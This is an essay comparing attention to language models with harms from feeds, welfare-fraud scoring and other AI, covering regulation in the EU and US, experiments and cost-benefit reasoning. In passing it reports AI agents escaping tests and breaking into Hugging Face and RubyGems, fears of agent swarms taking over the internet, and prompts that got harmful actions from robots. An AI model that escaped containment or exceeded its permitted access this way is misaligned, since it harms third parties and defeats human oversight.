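Chatbots also write as people do, which encourages users to see a mind behind the words and wonder what it wants, as hardly anyone does with a credit score. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans in 2023 whether ChatGPT could have experiences, and about two thirds thought it had at least some capacity for them. People who used it more were more likely to think so. The UN panel warns of a related mistake, which is to treat confident language as a sign that the facts are right.

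People who see a mind in today's chatbots might find it easier to imagine a hostile AI in the future. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers this plausible but says the specific role of anthropomorphism still needs to be tested. People also told stories about hostile machines long before any computer could hold a conversation.

Memorable events get extra attention too. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can recall examples. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed around 15 times as many. People are more likely to remember a story about hundreds of agents breaking out of a test to hack a company than one about a slight rise in anxiety among a billion feed users.

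Vividness can't be the whole explanation, because a driverless car that kills a pedestrian is just as easy to picture. Frightening stories also don't necessarily hold attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, report that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022 said that stories about superintelligent AI are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

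The speed of progress is a better reason for attention, because it affects how much harm a system might do later. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be 11 to 64 times as long after two years. Fast progress also creates work for researchers, because a study of what language models can do may need repeating within months. A good study of a benefits score may stay useful for as long as the office keeps the program.

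Language models are also convenient to study. A researcher can download one, or send thousands of questions to a company's model, and get results the same day. To study X's feed without the company's help, Gauthier and colleagues had to pay almost 5,000 people for seven weeks. Platforms have made independent research harder. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow popular posts on Facebook and Instagram.

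Language models are easy to study only in the laboratory. A researcher can find out in an afternoon how a chatbot answers a question about self-harm, but not how many people asked that question last week or what they did next. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold almost all the data on how people use their models, so outsiders have to rely on news of incidents or a few released chat logs. Companies have little reason to share records that might help someone sue them. This lack of data may explain why so few safety papers draw on systems in real use.

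Industry leaders add to the attention by warning about their own products. In September 2026, ABC7 San Francisco reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all warned of grave danger from AI within a few days of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of "serious" risks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AI could go "very badly". Elon Musk pointed to a 2014 post in which he had suggested that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By contrast, Meta and YouTube, which run feeds, have denied in court that their products harmed anyone, and a welfare office is unlikely to warn the public that its fraud scores could lead to disaster.

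Critics suspect that such warnings serve the companies by making their models sound powerful and drawing attention away from the harm those models already do. This may be true of some warnings, but asking for a slowdown is an unlikely way to promote a product. The September warnings also followed the resignation of a safety researcher and real break-ins by AI agents. Even so, dramatic warnings by famous people are likely to get more coverage than the evidence alone would. Sauvik Das, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC that media hype about existential risk is out of proportion to the likelihood of that risk.

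Some funders share the leaders' worries. Roytburg and Miller trace much safety research to effective altruism, which treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. Strauss and colleagues think both this philosophy and commercial incentives have pushed companies towards studying models instead of the products built on them. The two motives are hard to separate because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

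Safety and ethics researchers also mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were within one group or the other. A safety researcher might therefore go years without working with anyone who studies welfare scores, even if both want to know why a model reached its decision.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a *Washington Post* article a week later quoted critics who accused students and researchers of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and ignoring many others. The argument is that money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to a distant danger can't go to the people AI is harming now.

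*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human survival, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

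Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading the headlines about existential risk affected these ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
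| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it but did not consistently reduce their other worries. In the first study, it made them slightly more worried about immediate harms. In the third, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their main concerns.

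The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the only real sign of distraction, and it just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without a correction about three would look significant by chance even if all of them were false. The drop did not appear in the larger third study, which repeated the question.

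The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. Years of such headlines might have a different effect, and so might the more alarming events of 2026. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and discrimination a 9, whereas a minister with £10 million has to divide it and an editor has only one front page. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how ministers, editors or lawmakers make these choices.

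The evidence about institutions is mixed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms had held steady or grown. Publication counts fit this conclusion fairly well. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. However, their share at the mainstream technical conferences, where almost all safety research appears, fell to 4.2% by 2025.

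Some institutions have narrowed their work since that assessment came out in January 2025. Britain's institute set bias aside a month later, and the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* left out four subjects that the first edition covered. Strauss and colleagues found that only university researchers in their sample still paid attention to ethics and bias in generative AI. These changes look more like crowding out than the experimental results do, but fear of extinction may not be the cause. Political hostility to diversity programmes grew in the same period, and companies have commercial reasons to avoid studying their products' faults in public.

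Even a clear shift in spending wouldn't show how the money would otherwise have been spent. A government that spends £10 million testing whether language models help people make weapons can't spend the same money auditing welfare scores. But without the worry about weapons, it might not have spent that money on AI risks at all.

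## Do laws cover each kind of system in proportion to its risk?

Anyone can check which AI systems a government's laws cover and from what date, but nobody can know how that government would have spent its money without the worry about language models. Lawmakers can regulate AI by use or by model. Regulation by use imposes duties based on what a system decides, such as who gets a loan, whatever technology it runs on. Under regulation by model, the duties apply to any model that is capable enough, or that took enough computing power to train, regardless of what people later do with it.

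Regulation by use is awkward for a model with thousands of uses. If a hiring tool built on a language model rejects older applicants, the employer and the tool's maker are responsible, though perhaps only the model's developer can fix the cause. Regulation by use also can't prevent harm that occurs before a model is put to use, such as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Regulation by model misses simple software used for important decisions. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model needed a tiny fraction of the computing power behind a chatbot, and Robodebt needed hardly any.

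### How the AI Act treats uses

The EU's AI Act combines both methods, but the European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI almost entirely by use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing, notes that national governments and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. ChatGPT had come out while those negotiations were under way, and it had no single purpose by which to classify it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy still wanted developers of such models to regulate themselves, but the Parliament insisted on binding rules and mostly got them.

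The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. They include social scoring, some predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, and live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The newest ban, on nudification tools, also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it for nudification and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

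The next category below the bans is high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding on credit or benefits, and identifying people from recorded images. Providers of systems for these uses will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Most of the scoring systems known to have caused serious harm would fall into this category.

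These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission had asked for the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

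Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a type of scoring program is already on the market before the deadline, its maker can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design, though the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and has only gained time. She may be right about the burden, but someone whom a fraud model wrongly flags next spring can't rely on these duties.

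The Act leaves most requirements for cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery to each industry's own laws. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries have kept control of their own security. CFG's *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) warns that a platform like Palantir's can be used for both exempt and regulated purposes without meaningful EU oversight.

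### How the AI Act treats models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, which include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

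The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the duties for hiring software start. It can demand information and access to a model, order changes to it, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing to answer is itself an offence. The office is small for the job, and according to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety before the powers took effect.

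The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, a good approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is how many adjustable numbers the model contains and D is how many tokens it reads in training. A model with 400 billion such numbers that reads 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the line. One with 70 billion takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ on the same text, which is under it.

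This measure is convenient because developers can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, and models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. In 2023 the threshold was a little below the usual estimates for GPT-4, then the strongest model. But engineers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and R1 rivalled one of OpenAI's best models in early 2025. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk group, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't belong there.

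Most biological design tools probably fall outside these rules because they are too specialised to count as general-purpose. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold meant for these tools. It was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Donald Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports.

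### Feeds and the Digital Services Act

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to put the recommender systems of the largest social networks on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the final text left them out. The main European law on feeds is therefore the Digital Services Act, which requires every platform that ranks content to explain the main factors behind the ranking. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, assess each year whether their design endangers things like public health or elections, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. The largest platforms have had these duties since August 2023, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide sales.

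Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its first case, against X, in December 2023. Two years later it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, the company's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern ranking, but the Commission extended its investigation of X to the recommender system in January 2026. The following month it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. The Commission's December findings against Meta over scam advertisements are also preliminary.

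One reason for the delay is that research on feeds is mixed, which makes a "systemic risk" hard to prove. Simple duties are easier to enforce. In October 2025, for example, a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the personalised one.

### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The Commission's new powers over models may soon be tested. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported in July that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by AI agents. The AI Office later sent both companies formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations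 could open in December or January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report in which Barry Scannell, a lawyer, says the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping. A Commission official replied that the AI Office won't police tests as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, comparing this to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

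The Commission made the broader claim to Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties last for a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its main training run. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages.

The exemption looks weakest for models already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, because testing them is hardly research before release. The unreleased prototype that also broke into Hugging Face is a harder case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a systemic-risk model as being on the market if its developer uses it in its own systems, even for purely internal purposes. That still leaves a gap for models that a company only tests, and the most capable models all spend time at that stage.

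Compensation is a separate problem. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. A revised EU law on defective products, which covers software, applies from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so a company like Hugging Face would have to seek compensation another way.

### The United States

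US federal law places few binding requirements on developers of frontier models, and the main state law, California's SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales would be $1.5 billion.

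The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. An order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six of the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

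Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go much further: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause unintentionally. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. The White House has instead proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

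Other kinds of AI fall under a mix of old laws and local ones. Congress has mostly left feeds to the courts and the states. California and New York have passed laws against "addictive feeds" for children, and technology companies have challenged California's in court. A 1970 law requires credit bureaus to let people see and dispute their records, and lenders must give reasons when they refuse a loan. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, but Lucas Wright and colleagues found only 18 published audits among the 391 employers they checked. Employers can largely decide whether the rule covers them, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

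Carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the road safety regulator can force a recall, as no federal agency can for a chatbot.

### The classes compared

The table covers the EU, which has the most complete set of rules.

| Class | Main law | Who enforces it | In force? | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Digital Services Act | Commission for the largest platforms, national authorities for the rest | Yes | Platforms assess their own risks |
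| Scoring systems | AI Act, data protection law | National authorities | Data protection yes; AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 | Older systems can stay in use |
| Control systems | Vehicle, aviation and machinery laws | Regulators for each industry | Yes, but many AI requirements are still to come | Few rules written for learned controllers |
| Autonomous weapons | Laws of war | Governments and courts | Yes | No treaty specific to autonomy |
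| Biological design tools | None specific to the tools | Nobody in particular | No | Powerful tools need no check before release |
| Image and video generators | AI Act's labelling rules and nudification ban | AI Office and national authorities | Yes | Criminals can ignore labels |
| Language models and agents | AI Act's general-purpose rules | AI Office | Yes | Tests before release |

People who think language models are overregulated can cite the timing of Europe's rules. A European regulator can already recall a model over dangers that have mostly not materialised, while the duties for systems that score people for benefits, which have ruined families, won't start for another year. In Washington, the three strongest AI proposals all concern frontier models.

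But rules that take effect later can still be stricter. Lawmakers drafted the rules for scoring systems before those for language models, and delayed the scoring rules partly because so many companies needed standards to follow, whereas the few developers of leading models could start with a code of practice. Once the high-risk duties begin, the maker of a hiring tool will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling it and meet more detailed requirements than those for most chatbots. Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get government approval before releasing a language model, whereas European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale. The maximum fine for a feed under the Digital Services Act is also twice the maximum for a general-purpose model.

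Language models therefore seem to have been regulated late rather than too heavily. The EU began regulating the largest feeds two years before language models, and the US began regulating credit records half a century before them. Law and risk are most clearly mismatched for scoring systems, whose harms courts have documented in detail, and for military AI and biological design tools, which could do far greater harm and have few rules of their own.

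### Courts and older laws

Laws written specifically for AI may matter less than courts and ordinary regulators. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. A year later the Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, which brings it under data protection law. That year the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after false matches led staff to accuse innocent shoppers.

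Lawsuits have also cost the owners of feeds far more than EU regulation has. Meta will owe at least $12 billion under its settlement with American states, which is more than 80 times X's fine under the Digital Services Act. Language-model developers face similar pressure. Bot Mutiny lists an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a lawsuit alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

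In 2026 all the G20 members endorsed a non-binding framework that favours this approach, with rules for each sector and no new AI agencies. The approach works best where a victim can identify the harm and prove who caused it, as with a wrongful arrest. When harm is diffuse, victims can rarely do both, and a court can do little about a catastrophe except assign blame afterwards.

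## Is the attention to language models out of proportion?

People who say that language models get too much attention may mean that the harm so far doesn't justify it. They have a good case, since most of the measured harm from language models is modest, while scoring systems have already put innocent people in debt and in jail. They may instead mean future harm, in which case the answer depends on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Or they may mean that another hour or dollar would do more good elsewhere. This last question is the most useful one for someone choosing what to work on, because an extra dollar does little good, even on an enormous problem, if thousands of people already work on it or nobody knows how to make progress.

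### What one more person would achieve

Effective altruists usually approach this question by asking how large a problem is, how tractable it is (how much extra work would help) and how neglected it is. One way to combine the answers is

good done by one more person = S × T × N

S is the harm that a complete solution would prevent, T is the share of the problem that 1% more work would solve, and N is the percentage that one more person adds to the existing work. In the table, the size of the feed problem and the number of people working on it come from Vendrov and Nixon's old and very rough guesses. The other figures are invented.

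| | Feeds | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost per year (S) | 1 million | Unknown |
| People already working on the problem | 100 | 5,000 |
| Work added by one more person (N) | 1% | 0.02% |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more work (T) | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Share of the problem solved by one more person | 0.1% | 0.0004% |

On these figures, one more person working on feeds would save 1,000 healthy years a year. One more person working on frontier models would do as much good if the expected loss from those models were 250 million healthy years a year. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive would mean the loss of about 320 billion healthy years, at 40 per person, so the two choices would do equal good if frontier models had about a 1 in 1,300 chance of causing one each year.

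Respectable estimates fall on both sides of that line. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. A 10% chance spread over 30 years is about 1 in 285 a year, which would make work on frontier models more than four times as valuable as work on feeds. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance at 0.38% by 2100, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which would make work on feeds about 16 times as valuable.

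The guesses about tractability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten as well. Engineers could change a feed's ranking of posts in an afternoon, but the company would probably lose advertising revenue, so a court may achieve more than another researcher. Some precautions with frontier models are simple, such as cutting off internet access during tests, but nobody can reliably tell how a model will behave when it isn't being watched.

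The safety of frontier models is also less neglected than it was. In 2023 Hinton said that 99 very smart people were improving AI for every one working out how to stop it taking over (Hall, 2023, *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'*). Safety papers have since become far more common, though few are about takeover.

### Real harms and imagined ones

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a blunt case against this focus in early 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat of AI, and extinction a fantasy that distracts regulators. Many of their examples involve language models, including false text that makes good sources harder to find, and gig workers who label traumatic material so chatbots will refuse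 to produce it. So they want people to worry about different harms, not to ignore language models.

Bender and Hanna's list of harms has held up well, and the Grok images and the lawsuits over facial recognition are further examples of the same problems. But their view of the technology has not held up well. They wrote that language models cannot reason, compared them to Magic 8 Balls, and argued that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that its models solve new problems, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. That objection doesn't apply to the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because there was no earlier proof for the training data to contain. Bender and Hanna could still be right that present harms should come first, but they can no longer argue that the models are too weak to be dangerous.

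AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* is more careful. The group, which investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects mainly to how people calculate them. If someone counts all future generations, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs everything else, including any violation of people's rights. For example, a one in a million chance of saving 10¹⁶ future people counts as much as saving 10 billion people for certain, which is more than are alive today.

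This is a strong objection to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future. It is weaker against people who fear for those alive now, because the break-even figure of 1 in 1,300 included no future generations.

AlgorithmWatch also complains of false precision, because experts' probabilities are personal judgements about something without precedent. The estimates from Hinton and the forecasters differ by a factor of about 70, which rather supports this complaint. AlgorithmWatch also suspects that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple causes over those with longer ones. For example, violations of human rights might weaken democracy, which might stop countries from cooperating and so from dealing with an existential threat. AlgorithmWatch thinks this route to collapse is about as plausible as hostile AI, but acknowledges that the suspected bias needs more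 research.

Its argument about money has held up less well. It claimed that fear of superintelligence suits AI companies because it costs them nothing: either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training because of such fears, and the EU gained the power to recall a model for the same reason.

### Models and the people around them

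The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a different complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that technical research alone could not limit either the current or the potential dangers of advanced AI. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which treats a model as one part of a larger system of people, institutions and incentives. They noted that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

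Researchers use the word "sociotechnical" more than they apply the idea. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of work described this way, found 32 papers that treat alignment as a matter of safety limits. Their social part is typically a set of harmful prompts, a list of things to refuse or a scoring guide, often copied from an older dataset without anyone checking that it suits the people concerned. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters in other complex systems and instead recommends changes to organisations, such as senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons" who find fault with everything.

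In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) apply similar reasoning to last summer's events. They argue that because people choose which dangers to name and measure, risk is not an objective property of a model. After the Hugging Face break-in, news reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". The independent investigation described several human decisions that had contributed to the break-in, but left governance out of its scope. In their other example, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June over a possible way around their safeguards, then later lifted the restrictions without having set out a clear process or standard of evidence. Public discussion centred on what the models could do, and much less on who was accountable or what the people affected were owed.

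OpenAI's later reforms support Domino and Weedon's argument, since many of the reforms changed how the company works, for example by requiring a review before staff can use a new model. But a language model from 2023 would have done no damage in the same badly designed test, because it couldn't have found a way out, so the break-in required both a careless company and a capable model.

### The case for acting before the harm

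Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used to favour little more than disclosure rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so early rules could easily have missed the important ones. He had seen this in Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the unimportant ones are likely to take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

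He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify binding rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Discrimination and harm to mental health are not among the four. However, in the same essay he proposes banning the use of autonomous weapons within the United States and stopping the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance.

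In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show what can go wrong, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, work on frontier models has become more tractable as well as less neglected.

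In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a proposal for speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still calls stopping AI infeasible and undesirable. AlgorithmWatch objects to this habit of treating an AI future as settled instead of asking what kinds of AI people want.

Critics see a commercial interest in these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that every proposal benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Karpf is particularly doubtful about outside evaluators with desks inside the company, because he expects that if they earn a fifth as much as the people around them, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron and thinks it would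 work only if a government enforced it.

Karpf is less fair when he accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. In his June essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block Anthropic's own models, and in his September essay he asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Amodei can also be right even if he is self-interested. Jensen Huang, who dismisses Hinton's estimate as "not grounded on science", has at least as much to gain from his position as Amodei has from his, since Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on.

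Hinton no longer works for an AI company, so that suspicion applies less to him. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticised him for a different reason, telling Fortune (2023) that she was upset he had not spoken up about harm to marginalised people during his years at Google. Hall reports that Hinton answered such criticism by saying bias is "relatively easy to fix" compared with the other problems, provided the aim is a system much less biased than whatever it replaces. He also told PBS that many other people were already talking about bias and polarisation, so he wanted to talk about AI taking control.

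His first point is only partly right. Changing what the hospital program predicted removed most of its bias, but Amsterdam's engineers tried to correct their welfare model and gave up. Even an easy repair happens only if someone checks the system and can make its owner act, which the parents in the Dutch benefits scandal could not do. His second point is sounder. It is an argument from neglect, so it doesn't require him to think that bias is unimportant.

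Hinton considers the risk urgent because a takeover would leave no second chance. Constantin reports that Hinton told the Guardian nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison understates the drawbacks of caution, because a passenger can wait for the next bus, while a long delay to AI might also delay cures for diseases. People also disagree about whether the risk is 10%.

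The speed of growth is a better argument for acting early. Suppose a legislature takes three years from noticing a problem to bringing a law into force. A harm that grows by 10% a year will be a third larger by then, while one that doubles every six months will be 64 times as large. Three years is optimistic, since the EU's main duties for high-risk AI will have taken more than six. So even if a scoring system and a language model do equal harm today, lawmakers have more reason to start early on the language model.

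This argument depends on the assumption that harm grows with ability, which has been only partly true. Language models became far better at hacking in 2026, but the known damage from escaped agents is still small. Early rules can also address the wrong problem, as Amodei himself argued until this year.

### Language models inside everything else

The debate over whether language models get too much attention is changing because companies now build other kinds of AI from them. X's current ranking system borrows its design from a language model. In 2025 the Chinese video app Kuaishou described a recommender built much like a language model. It handled about a quarter of the app's requests, and users spent 0.5% to 1.2% more time in the app, depending on the version.

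In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest (2025) describe other harms that can arise when a recommender uses a language model. An older recommender learns mainly from users' behaviour, whereas a language model also brings associations from the text it was trained on. In one experiment they cite, a language model recommended cheaper restaurants when a request included names associated with Black people. They also warn of "sanitization", which may arise when a request clashes with the designer's aims or the model's learned tendencies, and add that efforts to prevent harm can themselves cause harm. For example, a model that avoids sexual content might hide health advice from someone who needs it. The paper classifies possible harms but doesn't measure how often they occur.

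Robots gain general knowledge in the same way. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, learned from text and pictures on the web before it learned to control a robot arm. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. But robots can also have the same weaknesses as chatbots. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues used carefully worded prompts to get harmful actions from three systems run by language models, including a robot dog and a simulated self-driving car. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving software includes a model, trained with Google's Gemini, that helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Waymo's crash figures don't show how much that model contributes.

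In hiring, the direction of the bias can depend on the model. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models on résumés in 2024 and found that they preferred names associated with White people 85% of the time. A year later, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that other models, when given realistic details about the employer, favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. An employer that changes its supplier might therefore unknowingly change which applicants it treats unfairly.

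Language models are being used in benefit decisions too. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a tool that reads the transcript of an unemployment appeal and drafts the ruling. Officials said it could cut several hours of writing to five minutes. A human referee checks each draft, but a lawyer for claimants warned that courts generally can't replace the referee's findings of fact with their own. If the model invents a fact and the referee misses it, a court may be unable to correct the error.

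These cases make a focus on language models easier to defend. If the same model answers questions, ranks job applicants and helps steer a car, one good study of its faults is useful in all three places, and so is one repair. Building language models into narrow systems also weakens one reason for thinking those systems are safe. A robot arm with a fixed program can do only what its programmers included, but one that runs on a language model has some of that model's breadth.

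The same focus can hide harm that comes from the institution. Kuaishou still judged its new recommender partly by time spent in the app, and a better model will be more effective at increasing that time. In Nevada, the danger to claimants comes as much from the limits on appeals as from the model. A laboratory test can show whether a model treats two résumés alike, but not whether a rejected applicant will get a reason or whether anyone will question the result. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose job candidates with advice from a biased AI and followed its preferences up to 90% of the time. An employer's human review may therefore offer very little protection.

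### Where the camps agree and differ

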